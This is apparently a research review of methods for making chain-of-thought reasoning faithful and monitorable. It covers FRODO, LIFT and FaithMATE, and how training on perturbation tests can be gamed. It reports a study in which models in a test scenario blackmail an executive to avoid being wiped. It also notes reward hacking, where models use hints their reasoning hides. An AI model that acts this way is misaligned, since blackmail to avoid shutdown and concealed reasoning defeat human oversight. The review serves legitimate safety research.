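One question is whether a wandering albatross could fly from Bucharest to New York without a rest. The albatross can travel at least 15,000 km and the distance is 7,670 km, so the answer is yes. The counterfactual text states that if the distance were more than 15,000 km, the bird would need a rest. Paul and colleagues expect this text to change the answer to no. But the text doesn't state that the distance is that long, so a careful reader would still answer yes. Llama 3 70B also answered yes, and Paul and colleagues marked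 it as unfaithful.

A chain that is supposed to be correct can have the same problem. One question asks what kind of water formation clouds produce. The listed answer is "beads", but GPT-3's chain explains how clouds form rain, which is another of the options. Training on this pair would teach the model to give an answer its chain doesn't support. Paul and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, which may have removed this one, but a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the chain leads to it.

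### What FRODO achieved

Paul and colleagues compared FRODO with a similar pair of models fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same kind of reasoning. The table gives accuracy for two of the four models they used, T5-3B (a 3-billion-parameter model from Google) and Mistral-7B.

| Question set | Options | T5-3B, ordinary training (%) | T5-3B, FRODO (%) | Mistral-7B, ordinary training (%) | Mistral-7B, FRODO (%) |
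|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 2 | 65.1 | 82.1 | 78.2 | 81.9 |
| QuaRel | 2 | 84.2 | 93.5 | 70.8 | 78.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| QASC (science) | 8 | 72.0 | 75.9 | 70.1 | 72.3 |

Accuracy rose on every set. The method also raised accuracy on GSM8K, from 17.8% to 21.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 40.4% to 44.6% for Mistral. With a smaller T5 model, removing the loss that targets the implied answer lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points, more than removing either the third loss or the writer's preference training did. Learning to follow wrong chains evidently did not stop the model from using good ones, and it may have helped.

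The evidence on reliance is weaker. Paul and colleagues had GPT-4 write a correct and a counterfactual chain for each question, then subtracted the reader's accuracy with the counterfactual chain from its accuracy with the correct one. The difference was 32.2 points after ordinary training and 39.9 after FRODO on StrategyQA, and 29.2 and 31.2 on QuaRel. Both datasets have only two answer options, so we cannot tell from these results whether the reader followed the chain or just reversed its answer. A better test would have used the same measure on OpenBookQA or QASC, which have more options, and also counted how often the reader chose the answer the chain implied.

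A larger difference can also come from better use of correct chains. Suppose that, on StrategyQA, the ordinary and FRODO T5-3B readers were as accurate with GPT-4's correct chains as with their own writers' chains, at 65.1% and 82.1% respectively. Subtracting the reported differences gives accuracies of 32.9% and 42.2% with the counterfactual chains, so the ordinary model would have followed the counterfactual chain in 67.1% of cases and the FRODO model in 57.8%. The true accuracies with GPT-4's correct chains were probably different, but this illustration shows that the published gain is compatible with FRODO following wrong chains less often than the ordinary model.

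FRODO gets some support from tests that removed parts of its training. The StrategyQA difference fell from 39.9 points to 34.6 without the loss that targets the implied answer, and to 36.2 without the third loss. Paul and colleagues also found that FRODO's chains did more to help a separate model predict its answers on StrategyQA than the comparison methods' chains did. This measures how informative a chain is about the answer, which is useful to someone monitoring the model, but a chain that simply states the answer would also score well.

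### The cost in accuracy

The two methods' results suggest different answers to whether improving faithfulness reduces accuracy. FRODO improved both accuracy and its measure of faithfulness. Swaroop and colleagues describe LIFT as comparable in accuracy to a model fine-tuned solely for accuracy. Qwen3-8B lost 3 points on GSM8K, which could easily be chance with the 300 to 480 questions they used for each set. But Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 0.50 to 0.41 on GSM8K, losing almost a fifth of its correct answers. That drop is probably more than chance, and it doesn't fit a general claim that accuracy is unchanged.

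Earlier work with prompts had found a similar tradeoff. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attempts to make models more faithful by putting examples of faithful reasoning in the prompt. Choosing the most faithful examples raised measured faithfulness but lowered accuracy on average, while choosing examples at random gave better accuracy and no gain in faithfulness. The paper concludes that none of its ways of choosing examples could produce faithful reasoning without losing some accuracy.

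There is a simple reason why full reliance might be costly. Suppose that a model's chain leads to the correct answer on 85% of questions, and that the model can rescue a third of the others by using the question directly. Its accuracy is 85% + 5% = 90%. If training makes it follow every chain to its conclusion, it loses the rescued answers and falls to 85%. In general, if c is the share of correct chains and ρ the share of wrong chains from which the model recovers, full reliance costs

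(1 − c)ρ.

The drop in performance shrinks as the chains get better. This may explain how FRODO avoided a drop, since it also trained the writer to produce correct chains. In a manual check of 100 chains, 77% of those from the preference-trained writer were relevant on QuaRel, compared with 74% after ordinary fine-tuning. On OpenBookQA, the figures were 59% and 54%. These improvements are small, so they are unlikely to account for all of FRODO's gain.

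This calculation explains LIFT's losses less well, because LIFT never trains the model to follow a chain to its implied answer. Those losses seem more likely to come from damage done by the training text. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter open model, on corrupted GSM8K solutions. Some examples had wrong reasoning and a wrong answer, some had wrong reasoning followed by the correct answer, as in LIFT, and some had correct reasoning with a wrong answer. Averaged over these kinds of corruption, accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean examples to 13.8% when every example was corrupted.

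Misra and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers on the original problems. Accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption, the same as after clean examples. After fine-tuning on just eight tiny examples with false sums, the model reached 69.3%, compared with 35% for reinforcement learning alone. The researchers infer that fine-tuning mainly taught the form of a solution, while reinforcement learning taught the reasoning. If that holds for larger models, developers could use reinforcement learning to recover the accuracy lost through LIFT. But this training might also remove whatever LIFT had taught the model about using its steps, and measuring accuracy would not reveal this.

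Han and colleagues evaluated twelve open reasoning models and found only a weak, statistically insignificant association between accuracy and faithfulness after controlling for model and task. In related models, adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning sometimes made the reasoning less faithful without reducing accuracy. These results are evidence against a universal trade-off between the two. Each training method probably has its own drawbacks, depending on what models learn from its examples.

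### Whether a model should follow wrong steps

FRODO trains a model to give a false answer whenever its reasoning is false. A model that follows its chain is easier to monitor, because a person who finds an error in the reasoning can predict its effect on the answer. But this training also discourages the model from noticing and correcting the error. When given the counterfactual chain about the Green Party, GPT-4 still answered that the party's members can't vote in the United States. Paul and colleagues counted this as a failure, although most users would want that answer.

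Their arithmetic results raise the same problem. They gave models original GSM8K problems with chains of thought written for altered versions. Accuracy fell by 56.3 points for ChatGPT but only 21 points for GPT-4, which often treated the steps as incorrect and wrote correct ones instead. ChatGPT counts as more faithful by this measure, even though GPT-4 was right to reject reasoning that used the wrong numbers and, if it wrote out the correct steps, its answer did follow from its reasoning.

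Other researchers instead train models to recover from flawed reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) introduces RECAP, which starts a model's chain of thought with flawed reasoning and rewards the model for overriding it and giving a safe, helpful reply. The researchers were concerned that a single flawed premise could easily bias a model's judgement of safety. A model trained to always follow its chain of thought would be easier to manipulate for anyone able to write into that chain.

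In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to mathematics. They started Qwen3-4B's solutions with one flawed step. One such step gave the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n. For a seven-sided polygon, the flawed formula gives an impossible 252 degrees. They rewarded the model only if its final answer was correct.

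| Training | Accuracy on clean problems (%) | Accuracy after a flawed step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on clean problems | 41 | 19 |
| Reinforcement learning with some flawed steps | 41 | 24 |

The study is weak evidence that the training worked. Amjith and colleagues call the improvement substantial, but each figure comes from 100 problems, and a difference of 5 points is smaller than its standard error of about 6. The study is more useful as an example of an objective opposed to FRODO's, since it rewards the correct answer after a wrong step, while FRODO rewards the wrong answer.

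*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) takes a similar approach with more natural errors. It starts training from the openings of a model's own failed attempts, so the model practises recovering from mistakes it actually makes.

However, rewarding only the final answer can encourage silent recovery. A model that ignores the false polygon formula and works out the answer elsewhere gets the same reward as one that points out the mistake. According to *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models often reach the correct answer after an injected error even though the written reasoning remains corrupted. A person reading such a chain would expect a different answer. LIFT's appended answers reward the same mismatch, so its answer supervision doesn't resolve the objection to following errors.

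Some methods train the model to write out the correction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) gives a small model a wrong chain and the statement that "the rationale is wrong", and trains it to write the correct chain. In a separate task, the model writes a correct chain, marks it as right and then answers. The final answer then follows from the revised text, although the model doesn't have to find the error itself in the correction task. RECAP's developers report that their models reflect on their reasoning more often after training, which suggests that at least some of the corrections are visible.

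Correcting errors openly in the chain removes much of the conflict between reliance and good judgement. If a chain contains a false step, a correction and then a new calculation, it implies the new result. A model that gives this result relies on its reasoning, even though its answer is the same as before the edit. FRODO's separate reader cannot make such corrections, because it receives a finished chain and has to answer. For such a reader, following errors is defensible if something else checks the chain first. In a single model that writes and checks its own reasoning, rewarding the answer implied by a false step would penalise the model for correcting that step.

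## When the faithfulness measure becomes the training target

Once a developer trains a model to do well on a perturbation test, a high score may stop being evidence that the model uses its reasoning. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. In the weak version, a model trained on a perturbation test would change its answers more often when its reasoning steps are perturbed but rely on those steps no more than before, while in the strong version it would rely on them less.

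The argument that training will have this effect has four premises:

1. Training favours whatever raises the score most easily.
2. Reacting to unusual text raises the score.
3. Learning that reaction is no harder than learning to read the steps.
4. Nothing else in the training objective penalises the reaction.

Even if all four are true, a model won't necessarily learn only to react. If the two behaviours are equally easy to learn, it may well learn some of each. Sensitivity would be likely to increase without any gain in reliance only if reacting were clearly easier to learn.

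### Objections to the premises

Training tends to exploit gaps in a reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make models use shortcuts, such as hints in the prompt, more often without their reasoning mentioning them correspondingly more often. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward depends only on the outcome. But training changes an existing model gradually, so the easiest behaviour to strengthen is often one the model already shows. Many models already follow altered steps. In Jia and Mu's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B carried injected errors through to a wrong answer in over 60% of cases on the two harder benchmarks. For such a model, following the steps more often may be the easiest way to raise the score.

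If the edits are unusual, a model that changes its answer in response to unusual text will almost by definition score higher. The CSR paper, *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, concedes that a model can game simple edits, and the version it rates as vulnerable to gaming still scored 71.3% on GSM8K. But researchers can choose edits that look ordinary. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), an altered step had to be within two tokens of the original's length, and its perplexity could not be much higher. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives each token. On GSM8K, the limit was 1.5 times the original perplexity, as calculated by the tested model. Training on such edits would give a model fewer oddities to react to.

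This filter is looser than it seems, because perplexity averages over tokens. Over n tokens, a ratio of 1.5 lets the probability of the whole text fall by a factor of up to 1.5ⁿ. The earlier change from 24% to 20% made one token about 10,000 times less likely, but it would pass in any text of 23 tokens or more if no other token became less likely. The filter removes garbled text, but it can let through a figure that plainly contradicts the question.

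Models not trained on these tests may correct errors in their reasoning instead of following them. Typing errors made the models in Yee and colleagues' study more likely to recover the correct answer, and GPT-OSS-20B usually corrected the errors that Kang and colleagues introduced. Training on a perturbation score would have to reverse this tendency.

The premise about ease of learning has the least evidence. A language model already calculates how likely each word is, so it has much of the information it needs to recognise a foreign step, whereas following the step requires further calculation. But a model that recognises the step still has to find a new answer, which following the step would supply. Which behaviour is easier to learn probably depends on the task. Gemma-2-9B often followed errors on harder arithmetic but rarely did so on GSM8K, where following them would be a new habit.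 No study cited here measures how quickly a model learns each behaviour. A researcher could train one copy of a model to give the implied answer and another to give any answer except the original and the implied one, then compare how many examples each copy needs.

CSR's objective has no other term that penalises the reaction, but FRODO's loss for the implied answer does penalise it on questions with more than two options. Rewarding stable answers after a paraphrase would discourage a model from reacting to unfamiliar wording, but not from abandoning its answer whenever it found a contradiction. The other terms in an objective can matter a great deal. Without answer supervision, LIFT's score more than doubled while accuracy collapsed.

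No study appears to have shown directly that a model trained on a perturbation test passes it by sensitivity alone. Such a study would have to show that training made answers change much more often without making them match the implied answers more often than chance predicts. The closest evidence is that models trained with CSR changed their answers after irrelevant edits, but process supervision produced about as many of these changes. The gaming argument is therefore a plausible prediction about some training objectives, and the evidence for it is indirect.

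### Selecting chains and rewarding reactions

The risk also depends on how training uses the score. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four types of failure, two of which are useful here. Regressional Goodhart occurs when someone selects the items that score highest on an imperfect measure. If M is the measure and G the goal, their simple model is

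M = G + random error.

Items with a high M tend to have both a high G and a large error in their favour. Suppose a model writes 40 chains for a question, and a researcher keeps the one with the highest faithfulness score. If true faithfulness and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the winning chain scores about 3.1 above average. On average, only half of that comes from true faithfulness, so in this simple model selection improves the chains, but by less than the increase in score. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes the same problem in systems that automate research, where ranking more candidates makes it more likely that the score overstates the winner's quality.

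Rewarding a response can do more damage, because training can raise the measure without improving the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call one such case the normal cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In this case, the incentive changes a cause of the measure that was hidden or constant when someone chose the measure. In a perturbation test, that cause is the model's reaction to damaged text. If the reaction is weak before training, most changed answers may come from reliance, but a penalty on unchanged answers can then strengthen the reaction.

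This can happen even if the model doesn't understand the test or intend to deceive anyone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) classifies active manipulation of a measure separately, as adversarial Goodhart. It also describes a more ordinary failure, in which informative answers may be both longer and better, but selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better.

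### What FaithMATE trains

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* provides the most extensive evidence on what happens when researchers train models towards these tests. In it, Sun, Wang and colleagues introduce a framework called FaithMATE. To test transfer, they trained models towards one faithfulness measure at a time and checked whether the others improved.

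Sun and colleagues used Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, with questions from OpenBookQA and LogiQA. Four of their six measures, which they call contextual, are the tests that Lanham and colleagues introduced. The fifth, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the question contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the chain of thought. The sixth, which they call parametric, removes the knowledge behind a step from the model's weights and checks whether the answer changes. They didn't train towards CC-SHAP because it takes about five minutes per question.

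For each question, the model wrote 40 chains. The researchers scored them on the chosen measure and made a preference pair from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring chains. They then trained the model in one of two ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the preferred chain.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred chain relative to the rejected one, while a further parameter limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour.

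Combining five training targets, two training methods, three models and two question sets produced 60 trained models. DPO improved the target measure in 29 of 30 cases, and supervised fine-tuning in 26 of 30. Three of the four failures under supervised fine-tuning came from training towards Adding Mistake.

FaithMATE uses the edited chains only for scoring, not in its training examples. It therefore teaches a model which reasoning to write, unlike CSR, which teaches a model how to respond to edited reasoning. FaithMATE doesn't directly reward a model for changing its answer after an edit, so its results test the gaming argument only indirectly. Its training can still make answers more sensitive to edits by changing the chains the model writes or, as a side effect, how it reads them.

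The table gives the transfer results. Paraphrasing scores are in percentage points of probability, averaged over three models and two training methods.

| Training target | Other contextual tests improved, OpenBookQA | Other contextual tests improved, LogiQA | Change in Paraphrasing, OpenBookQA | Change in Paraphrasing, LogiQA | Unlearning measure improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 12 of 18 | 13 of 18 | −0.2 | +1.8 | 10 of 12 |
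| Adding Mistake | 7 of 18 | 14 of 18 | −1.9 | +0.5 | 9 of 12 |
| Filler Token | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | −0.3 | +1.1 | 10 of 12 |
| Paraphrasing | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 | +0.9 (target) | +1.8 (target) | 11 of 12 |
| Unlearning | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 | −1.9 | +0.3 | 12 of 12 (target) |

The second and third columns cover only the four tests that edit the chain. Across both question sets, training towards one of these tests improved another in 96 of 144 cases. This is more than the half expected if improvements and declines were equally likely, but the improvement is far from reliable.

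Adding Mistake transferred worst on OpenBookQA and best on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues suggest that OpenBookQA questions often need only factual recall, so a model can bypass a corrupted step. They conclude that the tests share some signal but don't measure the same thing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* repeats the same transfer counts, so it isn't independent confirmation.

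### Mistakes and paraphrases

Training towards Adding Mistake worsened Paraphrasing in 8 of 12 cases, the strongest conflict between any two measures. Sun and colleagues suggest that training for sensitivity may damage a model's ability to keep its answer after a harmless rewording, which is close to the gaming argument.

To create a mistake, a second model replaces one word with its opposite "so that the text no longer makes sense". A nonsensical step may not imply any particular answer, and a model could get a good score just by losing confidence when it reads one.

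But the pattern of declines doesn't fit the explanation well. All six OpenBookQA cases got worse, but only two of the six LogiQA cases did, and one of those was a 0.4-point drop for Gemma with a confidence interval that included zero. Early Answering and Filler Token also reward changed answers, yet training towards them hardly affected Paraphrasing on OpenBookQA and, on average, improved it on LogiQA. Training towards the unlearning measure, which doesn't edit the chain, lowered Paraphrasing on OpenBookQA by almost the same amount as training towards Adding Mistake. The decline on OpenBookQA may therefore have little to do with learning to react to edited text.

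The changes are also small. After DPO training on OpenBookQA, Llama3.1-8B's Adding Mistake score rose from 0.097 to 0.191. Its Paraphrasing score moved from −0.022 to −0.038, further from the ideal of zero. The 95% interval for this change, from −0.050 to −0.007, excludes zero, so chance variation between questions is unlikely to explain it. Supervised fine-tuning produced a larger decline of 5.8 points. The intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they don't measure how much the result would vary across training runs.

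An average change of 1.6 points could come from very few changed answers. If losing an answer lowered its probability by 0.8, two more lost answers per 100 questions would account for the whole shift. It could also come from tiny shifts that changed no answers. In one published example, the score fell from +0.0002 to −0.0010, and the researchers treated this as a decline. Counting how many cases got worse gives a change this small the same weight as the 5.8-point drop.

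The direction of the score is also unclear. The printed formula for Paraphrasing is z − z′, the same as for the other tests. Under this formula, a negative score means the original answer became more probable after the rewording, so Llama's more negative score would mean that rewording raised the probability of its original answers slightly more than it had before. This would be a harmless departure from strict invariance. Sun and colleagues treat lower scores as worse, which would make more sense if they had reversed the sign in their calculations.

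Averages of signed changes can also hide instability. If rewording raised the probability of half the answers by 0.3 and lowered that of the other half by 0.3, the average would be zero, which FaithMATE would score as ideal. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) instead uses the absolute change, scoring stability as 1 − |z − z′|. Under that rule, the unstable model would score 0.7 instead of a perfect 1.

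Some of FaithMATE's numbers also conflict. One table gives Llama's original Paraphrasing score as −0.0144 and another gives −0.0222. The second is probably correct, since it agrees with the changes reported for the trained models. For Gemma, one table shows that training towards Paraphrasing improved the score by 1.05 points, while another gives the trained model a worse score than the original. These discrepancies are about as large as the effects themselves.

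An experiment by Sun and colleagues provides better evidence of a conflict. They merged pairs of trained models by adding together the weight changes from each, making six merges for each of the three models on OpenBookQA. All 18 merged models scored lower on Paraphrasing than the model they started from, including the nine for which one of the pair had been trained towards Paraphrasing. This consistency suggests a real effect, but the merges are not independent trials because they reuse the same few trained models.

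In the same FaithMATE experiment, merging the Llama models trained towards Early Answering and Adding Mistake raised the Adding Mistake score from 0.097 to 0.331, but the Paraphrasing score moved only from −0.022 to −0.025. If the merged model had learned to react to every edit, its Paraphrasing score should have changed much more. This is evidence against a severe, general loss of paraphrase invariance, but it doesn't rule out a model that tolerates rewording and drops its answer when it finds a contradiction.

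### Gains on measures that do not edit the chain

Training towards the contextual tests improved the unlearning measure in 40 of 48 cases and CC-SHAP in 42 of 48. This counts against the gaming argument, because both measures leave the chain unedited, and reacting to foreign text would not help when the chain contains none.

The size of the improvement varied with the training target and the dataset. On OpenBookQA, training towards Filler Token raised the unlearning measure by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.8 points for training towards the unlearning measure directly. Training towards Adding Mistake produced the smallest gain, 1.0 point, which is surprising if adding mistakes is the best test of whether a model follows the content of its steps. This ranking may not mean much, though, because on LogiQA Adding Mistake produced a gain of 2.0 points and Early Answering only 0.8.

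The unlearning measure also shares a weakness with the edits, since both count any changed answer as faithful. A model that had only become less certain could score higher on both, because it would change its answers more easily after losing knowledge or reading a damaged chain. Accuracy provides some evidence against this explanation. It rose in all 30 OpenBookQA cases, by an average of 7.8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 6.3 after DPO. On LogiQA, it barely changed on average.

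Accuracy rose for every target, so fine-tuning a model on its own chains might improve several scores regardless of how the researchers chose the chains. The study reports no model trained on randomly chosen chains, which makes it hard to tell how much of the transfer came from selecting for faithfulness.

Sun and colleagues recommend the unlearning measure as the more reliable training target because training on it improved the contextual measures, including CC-SHAP, in 47 of 55 cases. But they left out the Llama model produced by supervised fine-tuning on LogiQA because it did exceptionally badly. Including it gives 48 of 60, or 80%, slightly below the 83% for transfer from the contextual tests to the unlearning measure. The counts therefore don't support a clear advantage in either direction.

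### How the chains changed

The trained models' chains suggest how scores can improve without a change in how a model uses its reasoning. Sun and colleagues examined the OpenBookQA chains with the largest gains after DPO on Qwen2.5-7B. On a question about decaying vegetation, the model originally wrote that petrol had no specific connection with decaying vegetation, but still chose the option about petrol engines. After training, it wrote that petrol comes from fossil fuels, which form from decaying vegetation, and chose the same option. The Early Answering score rose from −0.14 to 0.99.

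This is a real improvement, since the reasoning now supports the answer. It is also what we would expect from how the score is calculated, because the drop z − z′ can never exceed z. A chain that leaves the model 95% confident can score up to 0.95, while one that leaves it 50% confident can score at most 0.50. Selecting for large drops therefore favours chains that argue decisively for their answers, even when the answers are wrong. On a question about which wheel would stop a car fastest, the trained model chose the wrong answer, claiming that wet brake pads increase friction because water acts as a bonding agent. Its Early Answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92.

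Gains that appeared only on Adding Mistake had a different source. In all eight such cases, the answer was correct both before and after training, and the chain mostly lost redundant text, shrinking from an average of 899 characters to 730. With fewer repeated facts, a single mistake is more likely to change the answer, even if the model relies on each fact no more than before. Shorter chains don't explain all the gains, however, because the average length on LogiQA hardly changed after training towards Adding Mistake.

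A developer could test whether training changed the chains of thought or how the model uses them by giving the trained model's chains to the original model and applying the same edits. If the original model's answers become just as sensitive to the edits, training mainly changed the chains. If only the trained model's answers become more sensitive, training changed how the model uses the chains, and the developer could then check whether its new answers follow from the edited steps.

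## Controls that separate reliance from sensitivity

Most perturbation tests change both a step's content and the naturalness of its wording in a single edit, so either change could have caused a different answer. Researchers can separate the two effects by varying content and naturalness independently in a two-by-two design. The edited step has either the same content as the original or different content, and its wording is either natural or unnatural for the tested model. Wording is natural if the model might well have written it at that point.

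One step in the television problem gives the share of television owners who have at least four sets. It could take these four forms:

| | Same content | Changed content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural wording | "Of those, 24% have at least four." | "Of those, 20% have at least four." |
| Unnatural wording | "Quantity 4-plus sets: 24 per centum of said owners." | "Quantity 4-plus sets: 20 per centum of said owners." |

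The researcher puts each version at the same place in the same chain, has the model write the rest, and records how often the final answer differs from the original. The next table gives invented percentages of changed answers for two models.

| Model | Natural, same | Unnatural, same | Natural, changed | Unnatural, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads its steps | 5 | 7 | 82 | 80 |
| Reacts to odd text | 5 | 70 | 12 | 78 |

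The usual corruption test produces only the last column, where the models score 80 and 78. But the second model also changes most of its answers after odd wording that adds nothing new, and it usually keeps its answer after a false step in familiar wording.

Two averages summarise the table. Let NS, US, NC and UC be the four rates in the order shown. Then:

- Content effect: ½[(NC − NS) + (UC − US)]
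- Unnaturalness effect: ½[(US − NS) + (UC − NC)]

For the model that reads its steps, the content effect is (77 + 73)/2 = 75 points and the unnaturalness effect is (2 − 2)/2 = 0. For the model that reacts to odd text, the content effect is (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5 points and the unnaturalness effect is (65 + 66)/2 = 65.5. With 100 independent chains in each cell, the standard error of each effect is between 3 and 4 points, so even a small experiment could distinguish these models.

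The averages can mislead if a model disregards steps that look unnatural. Suppose a third model scores 5, 7, 82 and 40. It follows natural steps as often as the first model does, but follows unnatural ones less often. Because its content effect is 55 points and its unnaturalness effect is −20, the averages might suggest that it follows its reasoning less in general than the first model does. Kang and colleagues' attention experiments suggest that GPT-OSS-20B behaves somewhat like this third model. Researchers should therefore publish all four rates as well as the averages.

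The design also cannot distinguish a model that reads its steps from an error detector, a model that abandons its answer when it finds a contradiction. Odd wording doesn't contradict the question, but both versions with 20% do, so an error detector could score 5, 7, 82 and 80, the same as the model that reads its steps. To separate them, the researcher also needs the implied-answer rate, preferably on questions with many possible answers. Of the 82 answers that change after the natural edit, perhaps 78 would match the implied answer for the model that reads its steps, but only one or two would for the error detector.

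### Matching the edits

The compared edits should be similar in size. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes one way to do this for prompt edits, which is to calculate the fraction of tokens an edit changes and then have a language model paraphrase the original prompt while changing a similar fraction. The edits should also match in position, for the reasons behind Garcia's protocol.

Matching alone may not be enough. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured how a model's internal representations shifted after different edits. Edits that changed the meaning shifted them more than similar superficial edits did, but rewrites that kept the meaning sometimes shifted them even more. The paper concludes that this comparison doesn't isolate meaning, because the edits mixed changes in content with changes in surface form. The two-by-two design reduces this problem by using the same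 odd phrasing with both 24% and 20%, so the phrasing cannot explain a difference between those two cells.

Harmless edits can also change answers. *perturber* (2026) reports that rewording science questions, without changing the answer options, turned some correct answers wrong even when a language model judged the edits equivalent in meaning. One kind of edit, which swapped easily confused words, changed about fifty answers in each model but barely changed any model's overall accuracy, because it corrected some answers and spoiled others. A researcher who compared only accuracy would miss this instability. The rates may differ for edits to reasoning steps, but researchers still need to measure the cells with unchanged content.

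The hardest cell to fill is natural wording with changed content. "Of those, 20% have at least four" is an ordinary sentence, but a model will rarely write it when the question gives 24%. One solution, used in *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), is to give a language model the opening of a correct chain and have it continue with a specified kind of error. In one example, a right-angled triangle has a side EF of 7 and sin D = 0.7. The correct continuation finds a hypotenuse of 10 and then √51 for the side DE, while the erroneous one calculates 7/0.7 and gives 10 as DE.

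Both continuations share an opening and a style, so if the model responds to them differently, a preference for familiar style is unlikely to be the reason. FACT-E uses the pairs to judge how well a chain's steps fit together, but they could also be used to test whether the model's answer changes. The weakness is that the model was instructed to write the error, so it may still assign the error a very low probability when its prompt doesn't include that instruction.

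### Resampling

Resampling avoids instructed errors by letting the model write alternative steps under the original prompt. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared this method directly with inserted text. In its main scenario, a model plays an AI assistant that reads company emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the assistant that afternoon. The paper studied chains from four open reasoning models that ended in blackmail, along with a related scenario that ended in whistleblowing.

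They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as an expression of doubt, a question about ethics or a suggestion to pause. The sentences came from four sources:

- The researchers wrote them by hand.
- They took them from another model's chains.
- They took them from the same model's chains in a different context.
- They had the model write a batch of possible next sentences at that point and kept those closest in meaning to the one they wanted.

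Sentences from the first three sources mostly had almost no effect on blackmail and whistleblowing rates. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The results were similar whether the researchers inserted the sentences at the most influential points in the chain or at random ones.

The next table shows what happened immediately after an insertion. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept to its plan. The last two columns come from another experiment, on math problems.

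| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect (%) | Blackmail: plan changed (%) | Whistleblowing: no effect (%) | Whistleblowing: plan changed (%) | Mathematics: no effect (%) | Mathematics: plan changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
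| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as sentences from other sources. But the rate of changed plans was only about 3 points higher than with handwritten text, a much smaller difference than the near-zero effects on final behaviour would suggest. In mathematics, the models ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often, though resampled sentences still scored higher on a separate measure of local effect size, at 3.84 out of 5 against 3.49 for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context, and conclude that the advantage of resampling may vary by domain.

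A sentence from the same model's chains is presumably in a familiar style, yet it had little effect when it came from another context. The researchers also tried an automated agent that could see the probability of each token while it wrote sentences to insert, but its sentences were still less effective than resampled ones. A researcher who uses style or average probability to judge whether an edit is natural may therefore keep steps that the model would never have written at that point.

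But the comparison doesn't hold content fixed. One handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one was "However, that's speculative", which followed a guess about whether someone might have the executive's passcode. The resampled sentence criticises a particular idea, and that alone could give it more influence. The filter was also loose, counting "Is there an action required for that?" as a sentence about consequences although it barely mentions any. So the study is good evidence that tests that insert foreign sentences can underestimate how much a model's reasoning affects its decisions, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from naturalness.

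The models in *Thought Branches* also had no training on perturbation tests. They tended to ignore foreign text, whereas trained models might overreact to it. Resampling would help in both cases because it leaves less foreign text in the chain of thought.

### The limits of resampling

Resampling takes many samples when a model rarely writes the content being tested. If a model writes the figure 20% with probability 0.0001, a researcher needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of getting it at least once. Macar and colleagues chose one model for a job-application experiment because its decisions varied a lot, and they note that their approach depends on such variation. Resampling therefore suits open decisions better than easy arithmetic, where a model may write the same figure every time.

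The main limitation they acknowledge is the amount of compute required. They sampled 100 continuations for each sentence in 20 chains per model. If each chain had 50 sentences, that would be 100,000 continuations per model.

Selection is another problem because a model is more likely to write a wrong figure when its answer is already uncertain, and an uncertain answer may change easily whatever the step contains. If the natural errors come mainly from hard questions and the unnatural ones from easy questions, the difference between the cells will partly reflect difficulty. Researchers can reduce this effect by using the same questions and positions in all four cells, although this excludes every question on which the model never errs.

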